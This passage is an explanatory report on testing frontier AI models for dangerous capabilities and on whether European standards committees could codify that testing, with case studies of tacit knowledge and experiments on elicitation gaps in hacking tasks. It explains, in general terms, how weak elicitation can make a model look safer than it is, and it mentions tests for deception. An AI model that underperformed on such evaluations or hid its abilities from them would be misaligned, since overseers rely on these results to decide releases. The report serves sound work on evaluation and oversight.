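# The concentration of frontier AI evaluation expertise and what it means for standards

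## How frontier models are tested and how European standards are made

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for abilities that could cause severe harm. A few AI developers and government bodies do most of it. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models to evaluate them, and it allows technical standards to specify how. Committees of experts from across Europe write those standards by consensus. They have not written one for this duty, and it is unclear whether they could, because a few organisations hold much of the practical knowledge and have not published it.

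### One evaluation from start to finish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations commonly cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act outside human control.

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a short account of who might do what with the AI and where the AI would make the difference. Suppose a criminal group with little technical skill wants to break into a company's network and lock its files for ransom. Security specialists split the attack into steps (get in, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine, reach the valuable data) and ask where the group gets stuck today. If the group gets stuck after the break-in, a model that writes convincing scam emails helps it little, and a test of scam emails would miss the relevant risk.

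Evaluators then design the task. They cannot let a model attack a real company, so they build a simulated network, for example one of twenty machines with planted weaknesses and a secret file on the last machine. The task has to be hard enough to represent a real attack but still solvable, so a human expert often tries it first. It also has to be new, because a model with the solution in its training data would pass by recalling it.

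Evaluators then have to bring out what the model can do. This is called elicitation, and it covers prompts, tools, settings, repeated attempts and further training. A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results, a way to keep notes during long tasks, and a set amount of time and computing power. Models sold to the public also refuse many harmful requests, so evaluators may want a version without that refusal training, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. All of these choices can change the result. The difference between a model's test result and its performance under better elicitation is called the elicitation gap.

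Scoring requires judgement even when the test is simply whether the model reached a file. The number of attempts matters a lot. If a model succeeds on any one attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 5%, that chance is 5% with one attempt and 64% with twenty. Which figure to report depends on the threat model. Criminals can try as often as they like, unless a failed attempt sets off an alarm. Evaluators also read the transcripts, because a model may fail due to a broken tool or a refusal, or succeed through a shortcut that no real network would offer.

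The last stage is to judge the results against a threshold. Several developers have published frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of capability. They mostly describe these levels in words, such as substantial help to an attacker with little skill. A score of 64% on one simulated network does not by itself show whether a model has reached such a level, so someone has to argue that the result carries over to the real world. A model that succeeds in the simulation can do the task, but one that fails might have succeeded with different elicitation. A developer that wants to release a model because it falls below the threshold is therefore relying on the quality of its own elicitation.

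Three groups test frontier models. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models, with full access to them and to the people who trained them. Government institutes get access to some models before release; the best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. External evaluators are other people or organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. There are few of them, and two that do this work regularly are METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

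Some of what these people know is in code and manuals, but some is probably tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can pass on by working together but have not put, or cannot fully put, into words. For example, an evaluator may read the transcript of a failed attempt and sense that the model would have succeeded with one better tool.

### How a European standard comes about

In EU product law, the legislator usually sets the outcome and technical experts specify how to reach it. The experts' text is a harmonised standard if the European Commission, the EU's executive, requested it and has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) likens such standards to officially approved manuals for complying with a law.

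The Commission begins with a standardisation request, which names the parts of the law to cover and a delivery date. The standards bodies can refuse, but they usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the date. For AI, the request goes to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. Their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, a standard should rest on "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Frontier evaluation is new, and it is unclear how much of it has been consolidated.

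National standards bodies send experts to the committee's working groups, which draft the text. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts, and confidentiality rules bar them from revealing working drafts. A draft moves on when there is consensus, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide for national members, defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. An expert who raises no objection to a clause on elicitation because they cannot judge it therefore contributes as much to consensus as one who has run many evaluations. If consensus fails, the internal rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026) let the committee's members decide by majority.

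The draft then goes to enquiry, a twelve-week period in which interested parties comment and the national bodies cast a first vote. Comments often conflict. The working group can look for a compromise, or reject a comment and risk a later "no" vote from the country it came from. It can also drop whatever has proved too controversial, as Pouget and colleagues point out, but the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for. If a second enquiry shows no consensus either, the committee has to abandon the project or publish it as a lesser document, such as a Technical Specification. A Technical Specification cannot become a harmonised standard because it is not a European Standard, although CEN-CENELEC list the format as suitable for evolving technologies and it seems to suit AI evaluation.

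The formal vote on the final text follows the enquiry. Where CEN leads the project, approval requires 55% of the votes cast, from countries that hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once over all members and once over a core group, whose vote decides if the two results conflict. The percentages exclude abstentions, and CEN expects a member to abstain when its country has no expertise in the subject. This matters more for frontier evaluation than for most products, because so few countries have the expertise. A handful of countries could approve a standard if the others abstained as expected; otherwise, many countries would be voting on something they cannot judge.

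The 2026 rules give members eight weeks for the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* cuts this to four weeks from late 2026. From early 2027 a draft that passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes will go straight to publication. The responsible committee must review a published standard at least every five years, but it may do so sooner and would have to for standards on frontier models.

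A published standard gains legal force only after the European Commission checks it against the law and cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the duties it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. The Commission says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to public authorities, which must disprove conformity. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them must itself show that it meets those duties.

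A text has to be fairly firm to qualify for this benefit. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's in-house scientists, rules out documents that contain only guidance and recommendations, and calls for requirements that someone can verify. Such requirements can be written as a process standard, which specifies the necessary steps and records, such as writing down the threat model and recording how many attempts the model had, or as a method standard, which specifies how the test itself is done, down to the simulated network and the tools. Pouget and colleagues contrast AI with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and leave non-experts to apply it. They expect AI standards to describe processes that still need expert judgement to run. They were writing about AI in specific uses, and dangerous-capability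 evaluation seems, if anything, even harder to reduce to a limit that non-experts can apply.

### What the law requires, and who enforces it

The EU AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Recital 114 adds that evaluation should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that the testing can be internal or independent. Neither text names a protocol, and the Act imposed the duty to follow standardised methods before the standards existed.

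Article 40 of the EU AI Act, on harmonised standards, is meant to close that gap. It extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models and requires the Commission to issue, "as applicable", standardisation requests on their providers' duties. That phrase seems to leave the timing to the Commission.

The Commission has not issued a standardisation request for general-purpose AI models. Its request of May 2023, known as M/593, and the amendment of June 2025, M/613, concern high-risk AI systems, which are AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices. The Joint Research Centre states that the request excludes the duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that no request for those models had been issued by then. The European Commission's *Notification system*, the public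 list of draft requests, had entries up to April 2026, and the only two on the AI Act were the drafts of M/593 and its amendment. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try out its voluntary code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. JTC 21 therefore has no mandate from the Commission to write a standard for frontier evaluation, and it is unclear whether it could write one if asked.

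The voluntary Code of Practice tells providers of general-purpose models how they can meet the AI Act. Under Article 55, they may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Following the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament timeline, so the burden of proof stays with the provider, although the Commission presents the Code as comparable to a standard in practical use.

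Enforcement has started all the same. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office can seek advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whose remit includes model testing.

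The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission asked, among other things, how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. A company that does not answer can expect a second request, and then a fine. The Office is already asking about evaluation, although no standard exists for judging the answers.

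### Four questions

Whether a committee could codify frontier evaluation is too broad a question to test directly, so we divide it into four smaller questions that evidence can address. Answering "yes" to one does not answer the next.

1. Is the expertise concentrated? This is partly a matter of counting who runs evaluations and who has the access to run them well. Concentration alone need not stop a standard, since the few who know could join the committee.
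2. Is it hidden? Developers and institutes have reasons to keep methods private. Rivals could copy them, a detailed test of weapons knowledge can double as a guide, and a published task can end up in the next model's training data. Hidden knowledge is at least the kind that its holders could choose to disclose.
3. Can it be written down? If much of the skill is tacit, the holders could be entirely willing and still fail to produce a text that a newcomer could follow. A process standard might then be feasible where a method standard is not.
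4. Can outsiders check it? When a developer reports that a model failed a test, someone without the same access may be unable to tell a weak model from weak elicitation. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises, argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, evaluation results included. One way to try is an embedded assessment, in which external evaluators work inside a developer for a period, with access to internal models, staff and records.

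## The argument that a committee cannot codify what it cannot see

Suppose the Commission did ask JTC 21 to write a standard for frontier evaluation. A sceptic could predict failure in four steps:

1. A committee can write a sound requirement for a test method only if enough of its members can judge whether the method works.
2. To judge a method, a person needs experience of using it or evidence about how well it performs.
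3. Few members of a European standards committee have either for dangerous-capability evaluations.
4. The committee must therefore defer to the few who do, or write something so general that it constrains nobody.

Roberts and Ziosi (2025) reach a related view in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, after interviewing 50 experts on AI standards. They think traditional standards bodies should stick to well-established problems and leave fast-moving technical questions to newer institutions. Their case study is fairness in language models, which is hard to standardise partly because people disagree about what is fair, and they do not claim that it generalises. The argument about hidden knowledge is a different one and depends on its own premises.

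### Judging a method without having used it

A committee can approve a good requirement that it does not understand, if the person who drafted it was competent and honest, so it is too strong to claim that members must be able to judge whatever they write. In that case, however, the committee's approval adds no assurance. That might be tolerable for an ordinary guideline, but a harmonised standard gives every provider that follows it a presumption of conformity, even if the standard contains a mistake.

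A handful of competent members may be enough if their interests differ. If a developer's employee and an evaluator from a government institute both accept a clause on elicitation, the other members have some reason to accept it too. They have much less reason if everyone who understands the clause works for a company it will bind.

Committee members can also do without experience if they have evidence of how well evaluators perform. Someone who could never build a thermometer can still check one in ice water. For AI, the equivalent would be to give evaluators a model in which its developers have hidden an ability, and see whether they find it. A committee could set a pass mark for this test without knowing anyone's techniques. But the hidden ability has to resemble the abilities that evaluators miss in practice, and nobody has a list of those.

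Another reply is that outsiders can check the result itself. This works fairly well when a model succeeds, because a reader can check the log without knowing why the prompts worked. It does not work for tests the model fails, which a developer relies on to justify a release.

### Whether the experts could join

Only a count can establish that few committee members have the relevant experience or evidence, but there are general reasons to expect this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that evaluations need data, logs and access to models, and that frontier companies hold most of these.

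Interviews suggest the same is true of other kinds of safety testing. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Those in industry said their safety evaluations relied on internal testing, user logs and user feedback, and did not use published benchmarks. Some did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. Five interviews are very few, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health and bias, but it would be surprising if companies were more open about tests for weapons knowledge.

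The obvious reply is that the experts could join the committee. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) makes this case for government institutes, which have their own technical staff and a mandate to work internationally. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a bolder proposal from the researcher Kristina Fort, who thinks the institutes could write measurement standards themselves. She thinks they could do this faster than the joint AI committee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC, although people may see them as less legitimate.

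Joining the committee would help, but experts who work for a developer owe their employer confidentiality. They can tell the committee that a clause is wrong but may not be free to show the data behind that opinion. The other members are then deferring again, though they can now ask questions and see whether experts from rival companies agree. That check fails where the rivals' interests coincide, and every developer would like the standard to require what it already does.

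### Process standards and method standards

The sceptic concludes that the committee can only defer to the experts or write empty requirements. Empty wording is easy to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use "techniques such as prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" in its in-depth evaluations. The developer could meet that commitment with either an afternoon or three months of work.

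A process standard can be much stricter than this without revealing anyone's method. It could require a provider to do the following:

- state before testing which result would stop a release
- test a version of the model without refusal training
- record every set-up it tried, including those that failed
- report the staff time and computing power it spent on elicitation
- continue until further effort no longer raises the score

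A committee could draft all of these requirements today, and it would be clear when a provider broke them. So the sceptic is wrong that a standard must be unenforceable if it leaves out the secret method. But an evaluator with poor skills and excellent records would comply. For example, the score may have stopped rising because the evaluator ran out of ideas.

A method standard would deal with this by fixing the task, the tools and the number of attempts. But it would age quickly, because developers can train their models on a test they know in advance, and new models may need new tools to show what they can do. Coverage is a problem too. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks can support compliance with EU rules, found large gaps in what existing benchmarks measure and advised regulators not to rely on them too heavily.

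Standards can also be written at an intermediate level of detail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how older risk standards divide the work. ISO 31000 sets out a general process for any organisation, ISO 14971 applies risk management to medical devices, and IEC 31010 helps users choose among assessment techniques. By analogy, a standard for frontier evaluation could list acceptable ways to estimate an elicitation gap and let the provider choose among them.

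Instead of prescribing a test method, a standard could require the provider to explain, with evidence, why a model's failure on a test shows that it lacks the ability. This would move the need for expertise from the committee that writes the standard to whoever reads the justification, which in the EU would be the AI Office. That may be worthwhile, given the Office's powers and its expert panel. However, it fits badly with the presumption of conformity, which calls for verifiable requirements, because only a reader with the relevant expertise can verify that a justification is convincing. This approach therefore seems better suited to a duty owed directly to the regulator than to a clause in a harmonised standard.

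Roberts and Ziosi would have formal standards cover what is settled and more agile partners write the detailed specifications underneath. One such partner could be Appia, an initiative that OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents as a way to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. Standards committees would still defer to others, but in a more organised way. Who controls the partner would then matter a lot, because its specifications would not need to go through the national votes and public enquiry that a European standard does.

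### Four reasons why know-how is missing

Secret knowledge and tacit knowledge are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably for the knowledge that is missing. Know-how may be absent from the public record for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Some evaluation expertise is commercially secret. A technique that gets more out of a developer's model in a test also gets more out of its product, so the developer could write it down but has good reason to keep it from rivals. The remedy is for the developer to disclose it, under contract or legal compulsion, to someone who will keep it confidential. An auditor or regulator is better suited to this than a committee that includes the rivals' employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party assessments of leading companies' safety and security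 practices.

Other know-how is hazardous or classified. Anyone who reads an answer key that separates a working weapon design from a flawed one learns where the flaw is. The key must therefore be kept from anyone untrustworthy, not only from competitors. One remedy is for a published standard to require providers to have their models tested, while a government institute with security-cleared staff holds the questions and runs the test. Most committee members would then be approving a test they are not allowed to read, but they could at least defer to a public body that answers to a government.

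Some methods are so new that no one has written them up, and their inventors may not yet know how well they work. Forced disclosure would produce several conflicting methods and no way to choose between them. The remedies in this case are research, time and documents that are easy to revise. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests a two-stage route for one part of the problem, the early signs that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Companies would first build consensus in their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and formal standards bodies would take over later. The industry would therefore start deciding what counts as good practice before the standards bodies did. Ziosi and colleagues similarly distinguish problems where scientific consensus is missing from problems where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. A standard can help people do what they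 already agree on, but it cannot supply the missing science.

Finally, some know-how is tacit, so being willing to share it is not enough. The usual remedy is to work side by side, which an embedded assessment would allow. The best evidence of this problem comes from sociologists who studied physicists.

### Lasers, sapphires and nuclear weapons

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill of building one reached Britain. He found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, visited them, and later interviewed their sources in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff exchanges.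 Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who had never built one failed, even though the source had all the particulars.

Some of this was ordinary secrecy. The British laboratories were competing, and one of their tactics was to answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that published articles were "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But openness did not solve the problem, because even the builders did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this could not do it. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.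 The success of another laser turned out to depend on an electrical property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant.

A method standard written early may leave out something important because the experts writing it don't yet know that it matters. For example, a committee of the best laser builders of 1971 might well have specified the electrodes to a fraction of a millimetre and left out the transformer.

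Collins chose a new experimental field, which he admitted was probably unusually suitable for his thesis. Frontier evaluation is also new and experimental, so for now that caveat does little to weaken the comparison.

His later study concerned the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibrating crystal comes to rest. A group in Moscow had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸. Until 1999 nobody elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western scientists doubted the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a team in Glasgow tried to reproduce it. Members of the team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian experimenter then spent a week in Glasgow, but the team did not succeed. They tried twenty ways of suspending the crystal and still failed. In June 1999, after another week with the Russian visitor, they measured more than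 10⁸. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what the visitor passed on could have gone into an article, had anyone known that readers needed to be told. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than the Glasgow team used, and he did most runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the waiting time. Other things were harder to write down. The Russians had published that the thread needed a film of fat, but no vocabulary existed for how much. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by drawing it behind his ear. Above all, the Glasgow team learned patience. They had tended to accept a value after a morning of consistent readings, whereas he would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it.

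This measurement closely resembles elicitation because its errors mostly run in one direction. Energy can leak out of the apparatus in many ways and make a good crystal look bad, but very little can cause the opposite error. A low reading might therefore be due to the crystal or the experimenter, just as a model's failure might be due to the model or the evaluator. An evaluator who stops after a morning of consistent failures may be making Glasgow's mistake. The asymmetry is weaker for AI, since a model can also score too high by recalling a leaked answer.

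Collins proposes that scientists report how difficult a measurement was: how many months the first success took, how many set-ups they tried, and how many runs a new sample takes now. Anyone repeating the work would know how long to persist. The proposal would suit a process standard well. An evaluation report could give the same figures for the best score a model reached, without revealing the technique behind it.

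Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the idea, because governments have spent enormous sums on making knowledge of weapon design explicit. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American designers for a 1995 study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. They said they still needed judgement to know which parts of a program to trust, and that a new designer took about five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and given up because the subject was "too dynamic".

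The history of copying nuclear weapons partly supports this argument. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years to build its version, slightly longer than the original project had taken. The British had a manual written from memory and people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, but they took five years and had to change the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that both countries also had to produce the plutonium, which takes years regardless of expertise, and that some designers had an interest in stressing judgement because it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests.

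The Soviet copy worked, even though the team had no personal contact with the American designers and had to rebuild the missing skill through its own experiments. Collins mentions that an Australian group also independently reported a high value for sapphire. Tacit knowledge makes copying slow and expensive, but outsiders with enough resources can recreate it. This suggests that a public body could develop its own skill at evaluating AI even if developers refused to share theirs, provided it had models to practise on.

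### Where the comparison with AI testing breaks down

Evaluators can copy most of what they work with, because the code, prompts, simulated network and tools are all files. So is the model, for anyone the developer allows to have it. Unlike the right amount of grease, a complete test can be sent by email, and the recipient can run it the same afternoon. The log of an AI evaluation can also record every command and reply, whereas the Glasgow team had to stand next to the Russian visitor to see what he did. If evaluators also keep their failed set-ups, an outsider can see where they gave up.

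Developers can also build skill into software. MacKenzie and Spinardi use the term "black box" for equipment that lets a buyer do what earlier teams had to work out by hand, and they accept that such equipment has made weapons development easier. Shared evaluation software could also make many routine parts of AI testing easier, so the sceptic's argument looks weak for those parts.

The comparison with weapons design seems to hold better for the skill of adapting a test. A copied evaluation reflects choices made for one model. The next model may need different prompts, longer tasks or a new tool, and evaluators cannot learn from the files how to find these. Although the weapons design software was also explicit and easy to copy, its users still relied on experienced colleagues when they went beyond familiar designs. Logs have a similar limit because they record only what the evaluators tried,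 so a reader cannot tell from them what a better team would have tried next.

Committees could probably standardise in great detail how to run and record a known test. Standardising the search for better elicitation would be much harder, and the credibility of a negative result depends on that search.

### Evaluations that already pass for standards

While the formal standard is missing, companies and governments already talk about AI evaluations as though they were standards, according to *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026). In other technologies, a group agrees on a standard and testers then check products against it. In AI, the evaluations came first, and the paper argues that they have replaced the agreement in political debate. A standard gets its authority from consensus, relevant experts and a procedure for hearing objections, none of which an AI evaluation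 needs. Because there is little agreement on which evaluations are good, a company can choose the ones that suit it.

Abdu and Jacobs cite the US government's decision in 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations at the centre of its work. They also cite Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI testing was far less developed than the testing of cars and aeroplanes and called for money to improve it. They read this testimony as a case for delaying regulation and putting industry's experts in charge, but it is also a fair description of a young field. Their essay documents how people talk but does not show that this talk changed a regulator's decision. Many of its examples concern fairness, privacy or child safety, where the dispute over values is more obvious than in a test of hacking skill.

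Their argument does expose the sceptic's assumption that the expertise that matters is skill in testing models. Someone also has to decide which harms to test for and how much help to an attacker is too much. Those decisions require knowledge of public health or policing, and a view on what risks a society should accept. An elicitation specialist has no special authority on these questions, and a broad committee might do better than a laboratory. Abdu and Jacobs want meaningful standards to come before evaluations. That seems right for goals and thresholds but wrong for methods, given how badly the early laser builders understood their own device.

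They also doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because it could add to the evaluations' undeserved authority. This could easily happen in the EU. A harmonised standard might require providers to use state-of-the-art evaluations without specifying which ones. Each provider would then pick its own tests, and the presumption of conformity would protect results that no outsider had examined.

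How likely that is depends on empirical facts. If competent teams test the same model separately and get nearly the same result, tacit skill matters little and a plain method standard might work. If their results differ widely, the same standard could give official backing to weak tests. It also matters how much of the missing know-how is secret and how much is tacit, because a regulator can obtain a secret document with a letter, but training people to elicit a model's capabilities well could take years.

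## Experiments on how much results depend on the evaluator

In the ideal experiment, several competent teams would separately test the same frontier model for the same dangerous ability, then compare their scores. Nobody seems to have published one. However, in many experiments a single team has tested one model in different ways, and in a few exercises government institutes have tested the same model and compared their findings.

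### What an evaluator can change

Evaluators usually test a model as an agent, which keeps acting until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. They call the program that connects it to a computer a scaffold, and they choose nearly everything about the arrangement:

- The prompt describes the task. It may also contain worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.
- The scaffold determines which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can see. A model can take in only so much text at once, so long runs need compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the record.
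- Reasoning effort is how much the model may write out for itself before each action.
- The token budget limits the whole run. A token is a fragment of text, roughly three quarters of an English word, and the count usually covers what the model reads as well as what it writes.
- The number of attempts matters, and so does whether the model learns after each attempt if it was right.
- Removing refusals stops the model from turning down harmful tasks.
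- Fine-tuning is further training, in this case on examples of the ability in question.

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can vary its prompt, scaffold and budget, but removing refusals from a closed model or fine-tuning it for dangerous abilities requires the developer's help. Most published experiments do neither, so they probably measure a smaller elicitation gap than a developer could find.

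### Scaffolds, prompts and tools

The idea that testing choices can matter as much as a better model is a few years old. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which improvements made after training brought models up to the level of much larger ones.

They also describe a case from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime, an effort at Google, then built a new scaffold for the same model, which exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. This is about the closest the literature comes to two teams testing one model for a hacking skill. The comparison was uneven because the second team knew the first score and wanted to beat it. The model is also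 now very old. Still, anyone who had relied on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

A later experiment found much smaller effects. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open models, called Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The testers ran every puzzle ten times and changed one setting at a time.

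Two alternative prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning made no significant difference. If anything, they lowered scores, with Model E's average on Intercode falling from about 68% to about 62%. Removing one of the main tools, Python, also had little effect on scores, because Python was still installed on the machine and the agents found simple ways to reach it. But token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so on a tight token budget the same change might have looked like a loss of ability.

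Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while Model F's barely changed, probably because Model F came with other settings that already limited randomness. A method standard that fixed one temperature for every model could therefore unintentionally handicap some of them.

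These results are consistent with the GPT-4 Turbo case, because changing a few words of a prompt is a much smaller intervention than designing a scaffold for one kind of attack. They suggest that evaluators should worry less about prompt wording and more about the resources the agent is given.

### Larger budgets

The best recent evidence on the elicitation gap concerns inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported tests of hacking agents given 10 to 50 times the usual compute budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens at the institute and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular, with models released before and during November 2025.

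Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and they rose more for the newer models. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Both organisations used private tasks, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, and AISI says its samples are too small to determine true success rates precisely.

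An attempt at the full budget cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Cost is therefore a weak reason to use a small budget on any single task, though the total grows quickly with hundreds of tasks and several repeats of each.

AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards once a model could do a full working day of expert hacking, the token budget would determine whether the same model fell well below or well above that threshold.

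The gap is largest for long tasks because they need more tokens. Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore stops agents on the hardest tasks first. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. For models from the past year, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

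Raising the token limit doesn't always improve results. In the joint exercise, Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench attempts it failed, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The agent had mostly been repeating itself. So evaluators can't tell whether a limit is too low from the number of runs that hit it; they have to raise the limit and compare the results.

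In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested where budgets matter by running six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks with the same scaffold. They used up to 100 tasks per benchmark and ten runs per task. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct. The table gives average gains in percentage points from three changes: raising the budget from its usual published level, letting the model resubmit answers within a run, and splitting a fixed budget into ten short runs instead of one long one.

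| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Resubmission | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
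| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added up. They also vary a lot between models. The 11.7-point gain for FrontierMath has a spread of 11 points, and that test had only twelve problems.

The starting budgets partly explain this pattern. The software benchmarks already had generous budgets, so there was little left to gain. AISI's July article reports a much larger improvement on software tasks, about 25%, but it starts from a budget of 1 million tokens. The size of an elicitation gap always depends on the evaluation used for comparison, so reporting the size without the starting point is not very informative.

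On HealthBench, increasing the budget alone hardly raises a model's score, but giving the same model several tries raises it much more. Evaluators could therefore easily meet a standard that required them to increase the budget until the score stopped rising, but that plateau would not be evidence that other changes wouldn't raise the score.

The best choice also changes between model generations. Ten short runs helped older models more than newer ones, and on FrontierMath the three most recent models tested did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. An evaluator who kept the procedure that worked best for last year's model would therefore have used the wrong one for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple scaffold and regard their gains as a lower bound on what further effort could achieve.

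### How many attempts, and who can recognise success

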